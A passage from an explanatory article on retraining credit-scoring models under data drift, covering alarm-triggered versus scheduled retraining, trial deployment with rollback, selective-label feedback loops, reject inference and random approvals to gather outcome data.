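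Other studies report better results for retraining after alarms. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), it was about as accurate as retraining on a schedule. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of computing-capacity forecasts, found little difference between alarm-triggered and monthly retraining in most cases. In one exception, the alarm triggered retraining before enough data from the new period had arrived. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), well-chosen detectors saved energy without losing accuracy, but an oversensitive detector used more energy than scheduled retraining and sometimes lowered a ranking measure by 1%.

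Rahman and Tabassum compared yearly retraining of a credit model with a policy that acted only on drift and poor performance. Over nine years, the second policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. The resulting models ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 64% of the time, compared with 66% for yearly retraining and 61% for the unchanged model. But the researchers chose the second policy's thresholds using the same nine years, so a lender setting them in advance would probably do worse.

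The invented lender should retrain on a schedule, perhaps yearly, and use alarms to start an investigation. It also has to wait for evidence. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, allow retraining only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough outcomes have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise the system alerts staff. If the lender wants outcomes for 70% of a year's loans made after the change, the earliest date is:

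- Start of the change + 12 months' outcome delay + 0.7 × 12 months ≈ 20 months

The lender can recalibrate sooner. Thirteen months after the change, it has complete outcomes for the 3,502 loans from one month, enough to measure a default rate of 6.5% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

### Trying out a new model

Sadeghian and colleagues also test each retrained model in live use. The new model first handles a fifth of cases, then all of them while the old model runs in the background. If the new model does worse or the inputs look corrupted, the system switches back to the old one.

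This safeguard can do more harm than good. The researchers compared policies on 13 data streams by counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and reversals. When the penalty for one retraining equalled that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the score on 11 streams. With larger retraining penalties, the full procedure beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within certain penalty ranges. In a test with subtly corrupted inputs, the procedure often switched back after the corruption began, but it scored 301,518, compared with 327,337 for retraining after every alarm.

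In a related test, the corruption was permanent, which favours retraining because a model can adapt to inputs that stay corrupted. A lender that intends to repair a fault shouldn't retrain on the faulty data, because the repair would shift the retrained model's inputs again.

A trial judged by defaults would take the hypothetical lender at least a year. Missed first payments appear sooner, but a trial on a fifth of its applications would produce only about 700 loans and perhaps a dozen missed first payments a month. That is enough to detect a disastrous model but not a slightly worse one. The lender should first test the new model on later loans held out of training and count how many current decisions it would change. It should also keep the old model available.

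### How past approvals shape the next model

Each new model is trained on people whom earlier models approved, so the one-input lender's next training set will contain nobody with many credit enquiries, and the new model cannot learn that enquiries matter. It may predict a 4% default risk for everyone and approve them all. Within a year, 12% of the borrowers with many enquiries would then default, and the next model would decline such applicants again. Keeping older loans to these applicants in the training data would prevent this cycle.

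Retraining can also make a mistaken refusal permanent. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using the example of a lender whose applicants would all repay. One group makes up 90% of applicants and another makes up 10%. The lender's model has one parameter. At zero, the model rates the groups equally, and raising the parameter improves the small group's rating and lowers the large group's. Any value above zero makes the lender refuse the large group. The lender then sees repayments only from the small group, so retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum. The model is unusually rigid because it cannot rate both groups as good, but the example shows that more retraining does not necessarily correct an error.

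One remedy is to give each declined applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities and train the model against the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending market, a model trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained on every applicant's outcome. A real lender would still have to justify the ranges.

### Inferred outcomes or random approvals

Inferring outcomes for declined applicants (reject inference) is attractive because it uses data the lender already has and requires no risky loans. The main objection is that the estimates often come from the old model, so the new one may learn its mistakes. Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's randomly approved loans to test nine ways of correcting for missing outcomes, and only four did better overall than ignoring declined applicants.

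| Training method | Default rate among the loans the model would accept |
|---|---|
| Ignore declined applicants | 23.9% |
| Treat all of them as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Infer outcomes for selected ones | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method performed best, but the gain was modest. They found more benefit in using declined applicants to evaluate a model. Their approach simulates many possible outcomes for each declined applicant from an estimated default risk, calculates the model's performance for each set of outcomes and averages the results. This reduced the typical error in the estimated default rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

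*Reject Inference Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that if past decisions refused too many people from a protected group, the inferred outcomes might amplify that bias. The lender should repeat its comparison of groups before using a model trained on those outcomes.

Approving a few declined applicants at random provides real outcomes instead. Suppose the invented lender approves 50 a month for its average loan of $8,000, and 25% default. Using the earlier profit figures, this costs about $48,000 a month, compared with $3.5 million in first-year interest on its other loans. A year of this produces 600 loans, enough to measure their default rate to within about 1.8 points once the outcomes arrive. Approving only applicants just above the 10% risk limit, who might default at 12%, would cut the cost to about $15,000 a month, but the lender would learn nothing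 about riskier applicants.

A lender that approves some applicants at random to collect training data can limit its losses by making smaller loans, though people may repay $2,000 more reliably than $8,000. Because a default also damages the borrower's credit record, the lender should exclude people who clearly cannot afford the repayments, even though it will learn nothing about them. It must also record each applicant's chance of selection, so that someone chosen with a probability of 1 in 100 can count as 100 similar applicants in the next training set.
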